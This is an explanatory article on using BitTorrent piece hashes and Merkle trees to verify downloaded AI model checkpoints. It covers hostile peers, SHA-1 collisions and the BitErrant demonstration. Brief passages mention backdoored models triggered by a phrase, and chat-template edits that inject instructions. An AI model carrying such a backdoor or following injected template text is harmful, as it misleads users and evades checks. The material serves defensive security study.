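# BitTorrent piece hashes as a model for verifying AI model checkpoints, and what they miss when the torrent descriptor is false

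## Background: hashes, torrents and model checkpoints

BitTorrent is a protocol for distributing large files in which the computers downloading a file also upload parts of it to one another. A downloader can take data from strangers because a small file, the descriptor, lists a cryptographic hash for every piece of the data, and the downloader's software discards any piece that does not match. The same design can protect AI models. A developer who releases a model publishes a checkpoint, which contains the model's saved parameters and the files needed to load it. The largest checkpoints now exceed a terabyte, and many users download them from machines the developer does not control.

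Piece hashes protect a download only if the descriptor is genuine. An attacker who replaces the descriptor can list the hashes of a different model, and every piece of that model will then pass the check.

### Hash functions

A hash function takes input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a one-line note or a 17 GB file. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, in a pattern nobody knows how to control. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing 64 characters instead of the whole file.

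There are far more possible inputs than digests, so some different inputs must share a digest. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find such inputs in practice. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes several forms of this requirement, two of which matter for downloads.

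Second-preimage resistance means that, given some data, it is infeasible to find different data with the same digest. Suppose a tenant signs a lease and writes down its digest. A year later, the landlord wants to replace it with a lease that has a higher rent. The new lease would have to match the digest the tenant already wrote down.

Collision resistance means that it is infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same digest. Without it, a landlord could cheat a tenant by preparing leases before the tenant signs. The landlord writes many versions of a fair lease and many of an unfair one, varying the spacing and wording, until one of the fair versions has the same digest as one of the unfair ones. Any matching pair will do, so the landlord doesn't need to produce a particular digest. The tenant signs the matching fair lease and records its digest, and the landlord later presents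 the unfair one in its place.

Starting early makes the landlord's work much easier, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common. In a room of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, but a person would have to meet 253 others for an even chance of finding someone with their own birthday. For a digest of L bits, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^(L/2) attempts, while finding a second preimage takes about 2^L. SHA-256 therefore has an expected collision resistance of 128 bits, which in Dang's terms means an attacker needs 2^128 operations. A machine computing 10^21 digests a second would take about ten billion years to do this.

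SHA-256's second-preimage strength falls somewhat as the input grows. According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, a summary page on the approved algorithms, the strength is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. A 17 GB file reduces it by about 28 bits to 228, which is still far beyond any feasible attack.

The gap between collision resistance and second-preimage resistance matters in practice for older hash functions. SHA-1, which version 1 of BitTorrent uses, offers less than 80 bits of collision resistance, while Dang puts its second-preimage resistance at between 105 and 160 bits, depending on input length. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

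The hash property a download needs depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants to alter a checkpoint after an honest publisher has fixed its digests needs a second preimage. Collisions become a threat when the attacker helped produce the original data. A dishonest publisher who can find collisions in practice could prepare two versions of a file with the same digest, give the harmless one to outside testers and ship the other to users.

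### Digital signatures

Anyone can compute the digest of any data, so a digest does not show who made or approved the data. A digital signature adds that information using two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing, as Dang defines it, applies a hash function to a document and then a signature function, which uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the document, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes. Because the signature covers only the digest, it is equally valid for any other document with the same digest. The landlord's pair of leases would therefore defeat it, which is why Dang rates a hash function's strength for signatures by its collision resistance, the weaker of the two figures. A valid signature shows that the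 holder of a certain private key approved the data, but the person checking has to find out some other way whether that holder is really the company in question.

### The parties to a download

In the simplest case, a downloader fetches a file from the publisher's server. A popular file soon needs more than one server, so other people offer copies on their own servers, called mirrors. A university, a company or an unknown volunteer may run a mirror, and the downloader can usually check that its copy is faithful only by comparing digests.

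The programmer Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent in 2001. According to *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008), its advantage over an ordinary web download is that people who download the same file at the same time upload to each other, so the source can serve very large numbers of them with only a modest increase in its own load. Each participant is called a peer, and the peers sharing a file form a swarm.

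The companion document for the newer version of the protocol, Cohen's *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (2008), sets out how a publisher starts a distribution:

1. The publisher starts a tracker, a server that puts peers in touch with one another, or uses one that is already running.
2. From the complete data and the tracker's address, the publisher's software generates the descriptor, which in BitTorrent is a .torrent file.
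3. The publisher puts the descriptor on an ordinary web server and links to it from a web page.
4. The publisher starts a BitTorrent program that already holds the complete data, so that the swarm has a first source.

The downloader clicks the link and chooses where to save the files. The downloader's program then sends the tracker the infohash, a digest of the main part of the descriptor, and the tracker replies with the addresses of peers exchanging the same data. The data never passes through the tracker. When the program has completed a piece and checked its digest, it tells its peers that it has the piece, and can then supply it to them while it downloads other pieces.

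In this arrangement, the downloader does not have to trust the peers to send the right data, but does have to trust the descriptor. In Cohen's account, the descriptor comes from an ordinary web server through an ordinary link, and the checks on the rest of the data depend on it.

A torrent can also be shared as a magnet link, which contains the infohash instead of the whole descriptor. The downloader's program gets the descriptor from peers and checks it against the infohash. Some AI developers have released model weights through magnet links. The French company Mistral AI announced its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023 by posting one on social media.

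### What a checkpoint contains

Most of a checkpoint consists of weights, the numbers that a model's training has set. Publishers split them into numbered files called shards, because single files of a terabyte are awkward to move and store. Around the shards sit a number of much smaller files. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a page on the largest public hub for AI models, lists 87 files with a total of 595 GB for a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The list is typical:

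- 64 weight shards, many of them just under 10 GB;
- an index of 23.6 MB, which records the shard that holds each named group of weights;
- configuration files, which give the loading software the model's dimensions and default settings;
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered units that the model processes (its vocabulary file takes 2.8 MB);
- a chat template, which lays out a conversation as the single stream of text that the model receives;
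- several Python programs, among them two of 78.6 kB and 53 kB that define the model's structure.

Checkpoints often include code when their design is new and the standard loading software does not yet support it. Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Its instructions on the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page use the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the loading software run Python files from the download on the user's machine. Someone could run commands on that machine by changing a few lines of the code, or add an instruction to every conversation by editing the chat template. A descriptor therefore has to cover every file, because changes to a small file can do as much damage as changes to a shard.

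Moonshot AI says Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company's model card for the earlier Kimi K3 lists the same number and specifies a four-bit format for the weights. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. A third party's copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 TB. The extra 0.16 TB is about what one would expect from the four-bit format's scaling factors and from weights stored at higher precision. The copy has 118 files, including 96 shards, most of which are about 17 GB. The smallest file with a listed size contains default settings for generating text and is 53 bytes.

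DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the other large Chinese release of 2026, is in the same size range. DeepSeek's page for the model lists dozens of shards of 13.9 GB each. The model card, which the Dell catalogue reproduces as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters in a mixture of four-bit and eight-bit formats, so the full checkpoint is larger than 800 GB.

### Why checkpoints travel through mirrors and peers

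A single download at these sizes is slow but manageable. Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Downloading becomes a problem when many machines need the same files.

The standard illustration comes from Dragonfly, an open-source system for distributing files between peers that was first built at the Chinese company Alibaba. In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Dragonfly, contributor Pavan Madduri describes a company with 200 machines for running AI models, each needing a copy of the same model of about 130 GB. If every machine downloads separately, the model hub sends 26 TB. If one machine downloads the model and the 200 share the pieces among themselves, the hub sends about 130 GB, a reduction of 99.5%. The post names the model as DeepSeek-V3 and gives its size as 70 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion;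 the figure fits Llama-2-70b, which the post uses in a later example. The same 200 machines would download 312 TB if each fetched its own copy of Kimi K3.

In the version of *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* on Dragonfly's own site, Madduri adds that hubs limit how fast each customer can download, and that a company pays for the same bytes again each time they cross the internet. Some organisations, including banks, keep their machines off the internet, so they have to bring a model in once through a staging machine and distribute it internally.

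Copies also multiply for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. DeepSeek's model card offers the V4 weights on both Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope. Volunteers and companies re-upload popular models under their own accounts, and some convert them first. The company Unsloth, for example, offers a compressed Kimi K3 that needs 594 GB of storage instead of 1.56 TB, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*. A converted model consists of different bytes, so the original publisher's digests cannot be used to verify it, and checking the download requires a descriptor from whoever did the conversion. Hugging Face's *Models*, the hub's public index, listed 3,192,960 models in late 2026, many of them conversions or re-uploads of someone else's work.

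### Three separate questions

Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint from a mirror or a swarm may want to know whether it is safe to use. That involves three questions, which have different answers and require different tools.

A failing disk, a broken connection or a malicious peer can change the data during a download. Software can check whether the received bytes are the ones the descriptor specifies, without any human judgement, by recomputing the digests and comparing them with those in the descriptor.

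Downloaded data can match a torrent descriptor perfectly even if an attacker wrote the descriptor. Comparing digests cannot reveal this, because the attacker computed the descriptor's digests from the substituted model. The downloader needs something that links the descriptor to the publisher, such as a signature under a key already known to be the publisher's, or an infohash obtained from a source the attacker does not control.

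**Is the model itself sound?** Even if the bytes match and the descriptor is authentic, the publisher may have trained the model carelessly, or somebody may have tampered with the training data before anyone computed a digest, so that the model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. The digests and signature would still be correct, so someone has to examine or test the model to find the fault.

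## How BitTorrent rejects altered pieces

This section shows how BitTorrent checks a download using the example of a single 140 GB file (140 × 10^9 bytes), the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each.

### The info dictionary and the infohash

A .torrent file is a dictionary, meaning a set of named values, in a simple format called bencoding. Bencoding writes a string as its length, a colon and the characters, so that "name" becomes `4:name`, and it writes a number between the letters i and e. The values that describe the data sit in an inner dictionary called info. For a single file, Cohen specifies four of them:

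- `name`, a suggested file name, which the downloader's program may ignore;
- `length`, the size of the file in bytes;
- `piece length`, the number of bytes in each piece, almost always a power of two;
- `pieces`, one long string that contains the 20-byte SHA-1 digest of every piece, in order.

Suppose the publisher chooses pieces of 16 MiB, or 16,777,216 bytes. The file then has 8,344 full pieces and a last one of 10,909,696 bytes. The software hashes all 8,345 and joins the digests into a string of 166,900 bytes. If the file is called model.safetensors, the whole info dictionary looks like this, with dots in place of the digests:

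`d6:lengthi140000000000e4:name17:model.safetensors12:piece lengthi16777216e6:pieces166900:...e`

The info dictionary takes up 166,990 bytes, all but 90 of which are piece digests. The infohash is the SHA-1 digest of the whole dictionary, so 20 bytes are enough to fix the content of all 140 GB. Changing the file's name, its length or any piece digest changes the infohash. Fields outside the dictionary, such as the tracker's address, don't affect it.

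Cohen's specification requires a program to hash the info dictionary's bytes exactly as they appear in the .torrent file, or to reject the file if it breaks the encoding rules. The program must not decode an invalid dictionary, re-encode it and hash the result, because the new encoding could differ from the original and produce a different infohash.

Most checkpoints have many files, so the info dictionary lists the files and their lengths, and the protocol treats them as one continuous stream in that order. According to *Bittorrent Protocol Specification v1.0*, a more detailed description that BitTorrent developers maintain, pieces may overlap file boundaries. One piece of a checkpoint could therefore contain the end of a weight shard, a 53-byte settings file and the beginning of the next shard. A user who wants only the settings file still has to download the whole piece to check that file.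 Publishers can avoid this with padding files, which align the start of each file with the start of a piece, as Hearn explains in *BitTorrent Specification*.

### How a program downloads one piece

When two peers connect, each sends the infohash of the torrent it wants, and they disconnect if the values differ. Each peer can then send a bitfield, a row of bits that marks the pieces it has. But a hostile peer can send the right infohash and mark every piece without having any of the data.

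Pieces are numbered from zero. To get piece 4,000 of the example file, the downloader's program takes these steps:

1. It finds a peer that lists piece 4,000, which covers bytes 67,108,864,000 to 67,125,641,215 of the file. Programs generally download pieces in random order, so that peers have different pieces to offer each other.
2. It requests the piece in 1,024 blocks of 16 KiB (16,384 bytes). Each request gives the number of the piece, the offset within it and the length. The requests may go to one peer or to many.
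3. When it has all the blocks, it puts them in order and computes the SHA-1 digest of the full 16 MiB.
4. It compares the result with bytes 80,000 to 80,019 of the `pieces` string, which hold the digest for piece 4,000.
5. If the two digests match, it keeps the piece and sends a "have" message to all its peers. Otherwise it discards the piece and requests it again.

An honest peer offers only data it has checked, so a false block spreads no further than the first honest peer that receives it.

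### Choosing the length of a piece

The publisher could choose much shorter pieces. The program would then find an error after downloading less data, but the descriptor would be larger and the peers would exchange more messages. A "have" message is nine bytes long, and a program sends one to every connected peer for each piece it completes. For the 140 GB file the figures are:

| Piece length | Number of pieces | Digests in the descriptor | "Have" messages to each peer |
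|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MiB | 8,345 | 166,900 bytes | 75 kB |
| 256 KiB | 534,058 | 10.7 MB | 4.8 MB |
| 16 KiB | 8,544,922 | 171 MB | 77 MB |

According to *Bittorrent Protocol Specification v1.0*, publishers once chose the piece length to keep the .torrent file below about 50 to 75 kB, presumably to reduce the load on the web servers that hosted these files. Under a 75 kB limit, the example file would need pieces of more than 37 MB. The same document recommends pieces of 512 KB or less for torrents of 8 to 10 GB, even though this makes the .torrent file larger.

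Pieces of 16 KiB would let a program check every block as it arrives. libtorrent's *smart-ban* (2011), a post by the BitTorrent library's developers, gives three reasons against them: the bitfields become very large, the "have" messages multiply, and the program reads and writes the disk in much smaller stretches. The developers considered the slower disk access the most serious problem. Version 2 of the protocol makes block-level checks possible by arranging the digests in a tree.

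### Getting the info dictionary from strangers

A magnet link begins with `magnet:?xt=urn:btih:`, followed by the infohash. A display name, tracker addresses and peer addresses may follow. If the link has no tracker address, the program looks for peers in a distributed hash table, a directory that the peers maintain.

*Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) describes how the program then obtains the info dictionary. When a peer that supports the extension connects, it announces its support and the dictionary's size. The program requests the dictionary in 16 KiB blocks, possibly from several peers. It joins the blocks, hashes the result and compares the digest with the infohash in the link. If they match, the program has the same info dictionary as someone who downloaded the .torrent file, and the peers who supplied it need no more trust than those who supply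 the data.

The blocks of the info dictionary have no separate digests, so a program can check them only once it has them all. For this reason, Hazel and Norberg require a peer with an incomplete dictionary to refuse every request for part of it. If the digest of the whole dictionary does not match, at least one block is false, but the program cannot tell which. Tixati's *Info Download*, a guide from the makers of a BitTorrent program, describes a process of elimination in which the program downloads the same blocks from other peers until some combination gives the right digest, then compares the correct blocks with those each peer sent earlier.

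Piece length also affects how reliably the info dictionary arrives. The dictionary fits into 11 blocks with 16 MiB pieces but needs 652 with 256 KiB pieces. If one block in a thousand is false, the smaller dictionary arrives intact 99% of the time and the larger one only 52% of the time. Shorter pieces reduce the amount of model data a client must download again after an error, but they make the descriptor easier to disrupt.

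### Web servers as additional sources

Many publishers also have their files on an ordinary web server. In 2008 Michael Burford, who worked on the download manager GetRight, proposed a way for BitTorrent programs to use such servers as sources, now called web seeds. His proposal, *WebSeed*, puts the servers' addresses in a field of the .torrent file named `url-list`. The program combines an address with the file names from the info dictionary and requests the data by HTTP or FTP. The servers don't need BitTorrent software or any changes.

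Data from a web seed goes through the same check as data from a peer. If a complete piece from a server fails, the program must close the connection and should stop using that address. This is stricter than the treatment of an ordinary peer, which is reasonable because the whole piece came from one place. The infohash does not protect the `url-list` field, which is outside the info dictionary, but altered data from a false address in the list would still fail the piece hash check.

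Web seeds suit large models. A university could host the 140 GB file on its own server without asking users to trust its copy, because any altered piece would fail the hash check. If a program requested the pieces one by one, the server's log would show 8,345 requests for a single file, and Burford worried that administrators would mistake such a pattern for an attack. GetRight therefore took pieces from peers in an order that left long gaps, and filled each gap from the web server in one continuous download.

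If a program has only a magnet link and a web server, with no peer online to supply the info dictionary, it can download the file but has no piece digests to check it against. The draft proposal *BitTorrent Magnet-URI Webseeding* would solve this by letting a magnet link include the web address of a .torrent file.

### What a forger would have to find

Suppose the descriptor is authentic and a hostile peer wants to change piece 4,000. The peer needs a second preimage, a different 16 MiB with the same SHA-1 digest. Each hash applies to one position, so the check also fails if the peer sends the genuine piece 17 in place of piece 4,000. It fails for a piece from an older version of the model too, unless the bytes at that position are unchanged.

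A SHA-1 digest has 160 bits, so a single attempt matches a given digest with a probability of 2^-160, or about 7 in 10^49. An attacker who doesn't mind which piece changes can compare each attempt with all N digests in the list, which raises the probability per attempt to about N × 2^-160. That is about 2^-147 for the 8,345 pieces of 16 MiB and 2^-141 for the 534,058 pieces of 256 KiB.

Some attacks do somewhat better than blind guessing, because a long input gives the attacker more intermediate steps of the hash computation to target. NIST's correction for input length takes 18 bits off the strength of SHA-1 for a 16 MiB piece. Subtracting another 13 bits because the attacker can target any of 8,345 pieces leaves about 129 bits. Pieces of 256 KiB give the same figure, because each is shorter but there are more of them. A machine that computed 10^21 digests a second would need about 20 billion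 years to carry out such an attack.

The practical attacks on SHA-1 find only collisions, so piece checking in version 1 still works against hostile peers.

### Wasting the downloader's bandwidth

A hostile peer can't get a false block accepted, but sending one still wastes data. A single false 16 KiB block makes the program throw away a whole 16 MiB piece, 1,024 times as much data as the attacker sent.

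This problem is worse for longer pieces. Suppose that each block comes from an independently chosen peer and that 0.1% of blocks are bad. A piece of n blocks then has no bad blocks with probability 0.999^n, which is about 98% for a piece of 16 blocks (256 KiB) and about 36% for a piece of 1,024 blocks.

If 0.1% of blocks are bad, a 1,024-block piece has a 36% chance of passing the hash check. A program that fetches all the blocks afresh after each failure needs an average of 2.8 attempts per piece, so it downloads 390 GB to obtain the 140 GB file. The attackers would have to supply only 0.39 GB of bad blocks to waste 250 GB. With 256 KiB pieces, which contain 16 blocks each, the same share of bad blocks raises the total to just 142 GB. If 1% of blocks were bad, a 16-block piece would still pass 85% of the time, but a 1,024-block piece would pass about once in 29,000 attempts, and the download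 would in effect never finish.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every block comes from a different, independently chosen peer. If the program took each piece from a single peer and one peer in a thousand was hostile, 99.9% of pieces would pass whatever their length. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2013), in *Preventing Piracy Content Propagation in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, put this into a formula. They were designing a system to obstruct the sharing of pirated films and wanted to know how many attackers it would need. In their model, an attack multiplies the download time by

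((k + n/2) / (n/2))^ω

where n is the number of honest peers, k is the number of hostile ones and ω is the number of different sources from which the program takes the blocks of one piece. The honest peers count as n/2 because, on average, only half of them have any given piece, while the hostile peers pretend to have them all. With 1,000 honest and 100 hostile peers, a program that takes each piece from one source needs 1.2 times as long as usual. A program that spreads each piece over 16 sources needs about 18 times as long. The formula assumes that the attackers have enough bandwidth to answer every request they receive, so it gives the worst case.

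Taking each piece from one source has a cost of its own, since a single slow peer can then hold up a whole piece.

### Finding the peer that sent the bad block

Version 1 of BitTorrent makes it difficult to ban peers that send bad blocks, because it has only one hash for each piece. If a 16 MiB piece downloaded from 50 peers fails the check, at least one of them sent bad data, but the client can't tell which because it has no hashes for individual blocks.

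Early programs counted each failed piece against every peer that had contributed to it, and banned peers with too many failures. This rule penalizes honest peers heavily, especially the fastest ones, because they contribute to the most pieces and so to the most failures.

A better method compares each peer's failures with its successes. An honest peer contributes to many good pieces as well as some bad ones, while a peer that only sends false blocks never contributes to a good piece. The libtorrent post quotes leaked emails from MediaDefender, a company that copyright owners hired to disrupt file sharing, as evidence that this worked. In 2007 its staff discussed a BitTorrent program that had banned any peer that uploaded bad data five times or more. A new version also took good pieces into account, and one staff member complained, "Now the only peers getting banned are ours."

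Greg Hazel, one of the two authors of the magnet link extension, developed a more precise method at the company BitTorrent Inc. It is known as smart ban, and libtorrent describes it as follows:

1. When a piece fails, the program hashes each of its blocks separately and records the digests, together with the peer that sent each block.
2. It downloads the piece again. If a peer sends a block that it also sent the first time, and the data has changed, the program bans that peer at once, since the two versions can't both be right.
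3. Once the piece passes, the program knows that every block in it is correct. It compares these blocks with its records and bans every peer that sent something different.

If the 0.1% of bad blocks all come from one hostile peer in a swarm of 1,000, that peer would waste 250 GB of the victim's bandwidth over the whole download without a ban. With smart ban, the program identifies the peer as soon as it has a good copy of the first piece that failed. On average, 2.8 attempts at that piece fail before then, including the first, so the peer wastes about 47 MB if the program works on one piece at a time.

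Smart ban still has to wait for a good copy of the piece, which can take a long time if there are many attackers. Some programs therefore stop mixing sources after a failure. irontide, a BitTorrent library written in Rust, has an option in its *ban.rs* called parole, which downloads a failed piece again from a single peer that was not involved in the first attempt. If the piece fails again, only that peer can be to blame. If it passes, the program has the good copy it needs for the comparison. By default, irontide also bans a peer's address after three failures. Version 2.1.0 of libtorrent still includes smart ban, according to libtorrent's *reference Plugins*.

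### Attacks on real swarms

Companies such as MediaDefender attacked BitTorrent swarms on a large scale in the 2000s, which let researchers see how well these defences held up. *A measurement study of attacks on BitTorrent leechers* (Dhungel, Wu and colleagues, 2008) examined attacks on leechers, the peers that have not finished downloading. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found two main kinds of attack, in which hostile peers either sent fake blocks or joined the swarm but would not cooperate.

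Prithula Dhungel later presented this research in a talk at Microsoft. According to the talk's announcement, Dhungel and Li's *Candidate Talk*, the researchers observed attacks under way on public torrents, both passively and by joining the swarms. They also attacked their own private torrents on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, using popular programs such as Azureus and BitTornado. The companies had curtailed file distribution on the older networks Kazaa and eDonkey, but they were "largely unsuccessful" against BitTorrent's leechers.

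Attacks on seeds, the peers that have the complete file, were more promising. A new torrent may have only one seed, and an attacker who found the torrent early enough could sometimes stop it from spreading at all. Piece digests don't prevent this, because a peer can use them to detect wrong data but not to recover the right data. The publisher of a new model would do well to start with several seeds or add a web server as another source.

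Five years later, Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger attack and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about leechers. Their system ran thousands of lightweight peers on a few servers. It sent only one fake block per targeted piece to save bandwidth, and kept changing the addresses it used to send blocks to the same victim to avoid bans. The researchers ran two ordinary BitTorrent programs on the same network, one with a filter that rejected the attackers' connections, and compared their progress.

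With the program BitComet, which usually takes all the blocks of a piece from one peer, the fake blocks made downloads 6 to 22 times as long. The factor of 22 occurred with about 11 hostile peers for every honest one, a case for which the formula gives 23. The other measurements fit the formula less well, and the download was slower with 2 hostile peers per honest one than with 7. BitSpirit, which takes the blocks of a piece from several peers, made so little progress with 2 hostile peers per honest one that the researchers recorded its download time as infinite.

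In another test, the researchers attacked three programs in a swarm of about 7,000 peers, 4,000 of them seeds. The estimated download time rose 5-fold for uTorrent and 150-fold for Vuze, the later name of Azureus, while BitSpirit again would never have finished. This test combined fake blocks with a second attack, in which hostile peers occupied the victim's connections without sending anything useful, so piece checking alone does not explain the differences between the programs.

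Surprisingly, Vuze still did much worse than uTorrent. As Zhang and colleagues describe the two programs, Vuze kept each failed piece and compared it block by block with a good copy, which showed exactly which peers had sent bad data. The version of uTorrent they describe only counted failures, and their attack exploited this to get honest peers banned along with hostile ones. They attribute uTorrent's better result mainly to the way it dropped connections that delivered little and looked for faster peers.

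Dhungel and colleagues studied the attacks that companies were carrying out at the time, while Zhang and colleagues built an attack to exploit weaknesses in particular programs and tried it on a handful of downloads. Zhang's attack at least tripled download times in most cases, which shows how much a determined attacker could slow the programs of the time. It also shows the limits of banning, because a ban removes only one address, and an attacker with many addresses can return under another and spoil the next piece.

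## Hash trees and the replacement of SHA-1 in BitTorrent version 2

In BitTorrent version 1, checking every 16 KiB block of the 140 GB example file would put 171 MB of digests into the info dictionary. Version 2 allows the same check with an info dictionary of under 200 bytes because it arranges the digests in a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in a 1987 paper. Version 2 also replaces SHA-1 with SHA-256, which matters most when the descriptor's author is dishonest.

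### A tree for a file of four blocks

The publisher's software cuts each file into blocks of 16 KiB and computes the SHA-256 digest of each block. These digests are the leaves of the tree. The software joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair to get the next row, then repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. For a file of four blocks, with H for SHA-256 and + for joining two digests, the tree looks like this:

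```
                     root = H(P0 + P1)
                    /                 \
        P0 = H(L0 + L1)             P1 = H(L2 + L3)
         /          \                /          \
   L0 = H(B0)   L1 = H(B1)     L2 = H(B2)   L3 = H(B3)
       |            |              |            |
    block B0     block B1       block B2     block B3
```

Suppose a downloader already has the root and receives block B2 from a stranger. To check it, the downloader's program needs two more digests, L3 and P0, which may also come from strangers:

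1. It hashes B2 to get L2.
2. It joins L2 and L3 and hashes them to get P1.
3. It joins P0 and P1, hashes them and compares the result with the root.

A peer cannot make a false B2 pass verification by inventing values for L3 and P0, because at some step those values would have to produce a digest that the root has already fixed. That would require finding a second preimage.

The number of leaves in this kind of binary tree must be a power of two. If the file had only three blocks, the software would put 32 zero bytes in place of L3. If the last block of a file is shorter than 16 KiB, the software hashes it without padding.

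Files of different lengths can have the same root. A 64-byte file containing just the digests P0 and P1 would have the same root as the four-block file, because its only leaf would be H(P0 + P1). The info dictionary therefore lists each file's length beside its root.

Hash trees in BitTorrent are older than version 2. In *Merkle hash torrent extension*, Bakker (2009) proposed a single SHA-1 tree over all the files of a torrent, with whole pieces as the leaves. Peers sent each piece with the digests needed to check it. Bakker wanted smaller .torrent files, and also smaller pieces, since a peer can't pass on a piece until it has all of it.

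Version 2 gives every file its own hash tree, so identical files have the same root in every torrent. *BitTorrent v2*, the post announcing libtorrent's support for the format, points out that programs can then find the same file in several swarms. If a developer re-released a model with a corrected chat template, users could tell from the roots that the weight shards had not changed. The root matches the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest only for files of up to 16 KiB, so users can't compare a larger file's root with a SHA-256 digest on a web page.

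### The 140 GB file as a tree

The 140 GB example file has 8,544,922 blocks. A tree with 2^23 leaves would be slightly too small, so the software uses 2^24 and fills the remaining 8.2 million places with zeros. To check any block against the root, the program needs one 32-byte sibling digest at each of the 24 levels below the root, or 768 bytes in total.

Version 2 still uses pieces, and a piece's digest is the tree node that covers all its blocks. A 16 MiB piece contains 1,024 blocks, so its digest is ten levels above the leaves. A program that has already checked the piece digest needs only ten sibling digests from below it, or 320 bytes, to check a block in that piece.

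The file's info dictionary now contains a name, a length, a piece length, a version number and one root. It takes up 181 bytes, compared with 166,990 in version 1. The piece digests are in a separate part of the .torrent file, `piece layers`, where they take up 267,040 bytes. The whole .torrent file is larger than in version 1 because SHA-256 digests are longer than SHA-1 digests.

The `piece layers` field is outside the info dictionary, so the infohash does not cover it directly. The client has to rebuild each file's root from the piece digests and compare it with the root in the info dictionary. Under Cohen's specification, a torrent is invalid if the two roots don't match, so the client can detect an altered piece digest.

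### Getting the digests from peers

A downloader who starts from a magnet link gets the info dictionary from peers, without the piece digests. The dictionary is 181 bytes and fits into one 16 KiB block, so a false one can be traced to the peer that sent it. A dictionary for the 118 files of Kimi K3 would also fit, at about 13 kB.

The program then asks peers for piece digests by sending a hash request. The request gives the root hash of the file's tree, the layer of the tree, the position of the first digest, the number of digests, and the number of higher layers from which the peer should add sibling digests. The number of digests must be a power of two and should not exceed 512.

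To get the digest of piece 4,000, for example, the program can request the 512 piece digests starting at number 3,584. Hashing these together gives a node nine levels higher in the tree and five levels below the root, so the peer also sends the five sibling digests needed to compute the root. The reply contains 16,544 bytes of digests, which the program can check against the root immediately. Seventeen such requests cover the whole file.

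Each reply passes or fails by itself, unlike the blocks of a version 1 info dictionary.

Checking single blocks also requires the leaves. All the leaves of the example file come to 273 MB, about 0.2% of the data, but a program could check whole pieces first and request leaves only for those that fail. Each piece has 1,024 leaves, which take up 32 KiB. A peer may normally refuse a hash request, but Cohen's specification forbids it to send a block and then refuse an immediate request for the leaves needed to check that block.

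### The cost of a bad block

Section by section, the tree narrows down what a program has to throw away. The table compares it with version 1 and with a single digest for the whole file, again assuming that each block comes from an independently chosen peer:

| Smallest unit with its own digest | Fetched again after one bad block | Total download if 0.1% of blocks are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 16 KiB block (version 2) | 16 KiB | 140.14 GB |
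| 16 MiB piece (version 1) | 16 MiB | 390 GB |
| Whole file | 140 GB | never finishes in practice |

The program can also identify the peer that sent a bad block. It verifies the block's digest against the root before checking the block itself, so any mismatch must be the sender's fault. libtorrent describes this as a great improvement on smart ban. A program that has the block digests can ban a hostile peer after 16 KiB, instead of the 47 MB in the earlier example.

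An attacker with many addresses can still return under a new one, but now spoils one block per address instead of a whole piece. The hash tree does not stop peers from occupying connections without sending data.

### Collisions in SHA-1

According to libtorrent, work on version 2 began as an effort to replace SHA-1, shortly after Google announced a collision in 2017. The new hash function would break compatibility anyway, so the developers also made other changes, including adding hash trees. The history of Cohen's specification dates the version 2 format to May 2017.

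Marc Stevens and colleagues at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI had found the collision and described it in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017). They produced two PDF documents that look different but have the same SHA-1 digest. This took the equivalent of 2^63.1 calls to SHA-1's inner function, or about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics card time, spread over many machines. A brute-force search would have taken more than 100,000 times as long.

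In a plain collision, both files begin with the same data, and the attacker has little control over the short section where they differ. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes the bytes that make the digests match. They rented 900 gaming graphics cards for two months and paid US$75,000. They estimated that the attack could cost US$45,000 with cheaper rental and no wasted time, and that a plain collision would cost US$11,000.

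A forger doesn't even have to compute a new SHA-1 collision, because anyone can reuse a published one. SHA-1 processes its input in 64-byte chunks and carries a 160-bit internal state from one chunk to the next. Once two inputs have reached the same state, adding the same data to both gives the same final digest. *Why the SHA-1 collision means you should stop using the algorithm* (Grooten, 2017) describes how Andrew Whalley, a security researcher at Google, used this to make two web pages. He began each page with one of the two published colliding inputs and added the same program to both. The program read one of the bytes that differed and used its value to choose which picture to display.

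### One torrent with two contents

In March 2017, a demonstration called BitErrant applied the same trick to BitTorrent. Grooten explains that its makers built two Windows programs that differed in one piece but had the same SHA-1 piece hashes, so the same .torrent file matched both. The differing bytes served as a decryption key. In one program they unlocked hidden malicious code, while in the other the code stayed encrypted and the program looked harmless.

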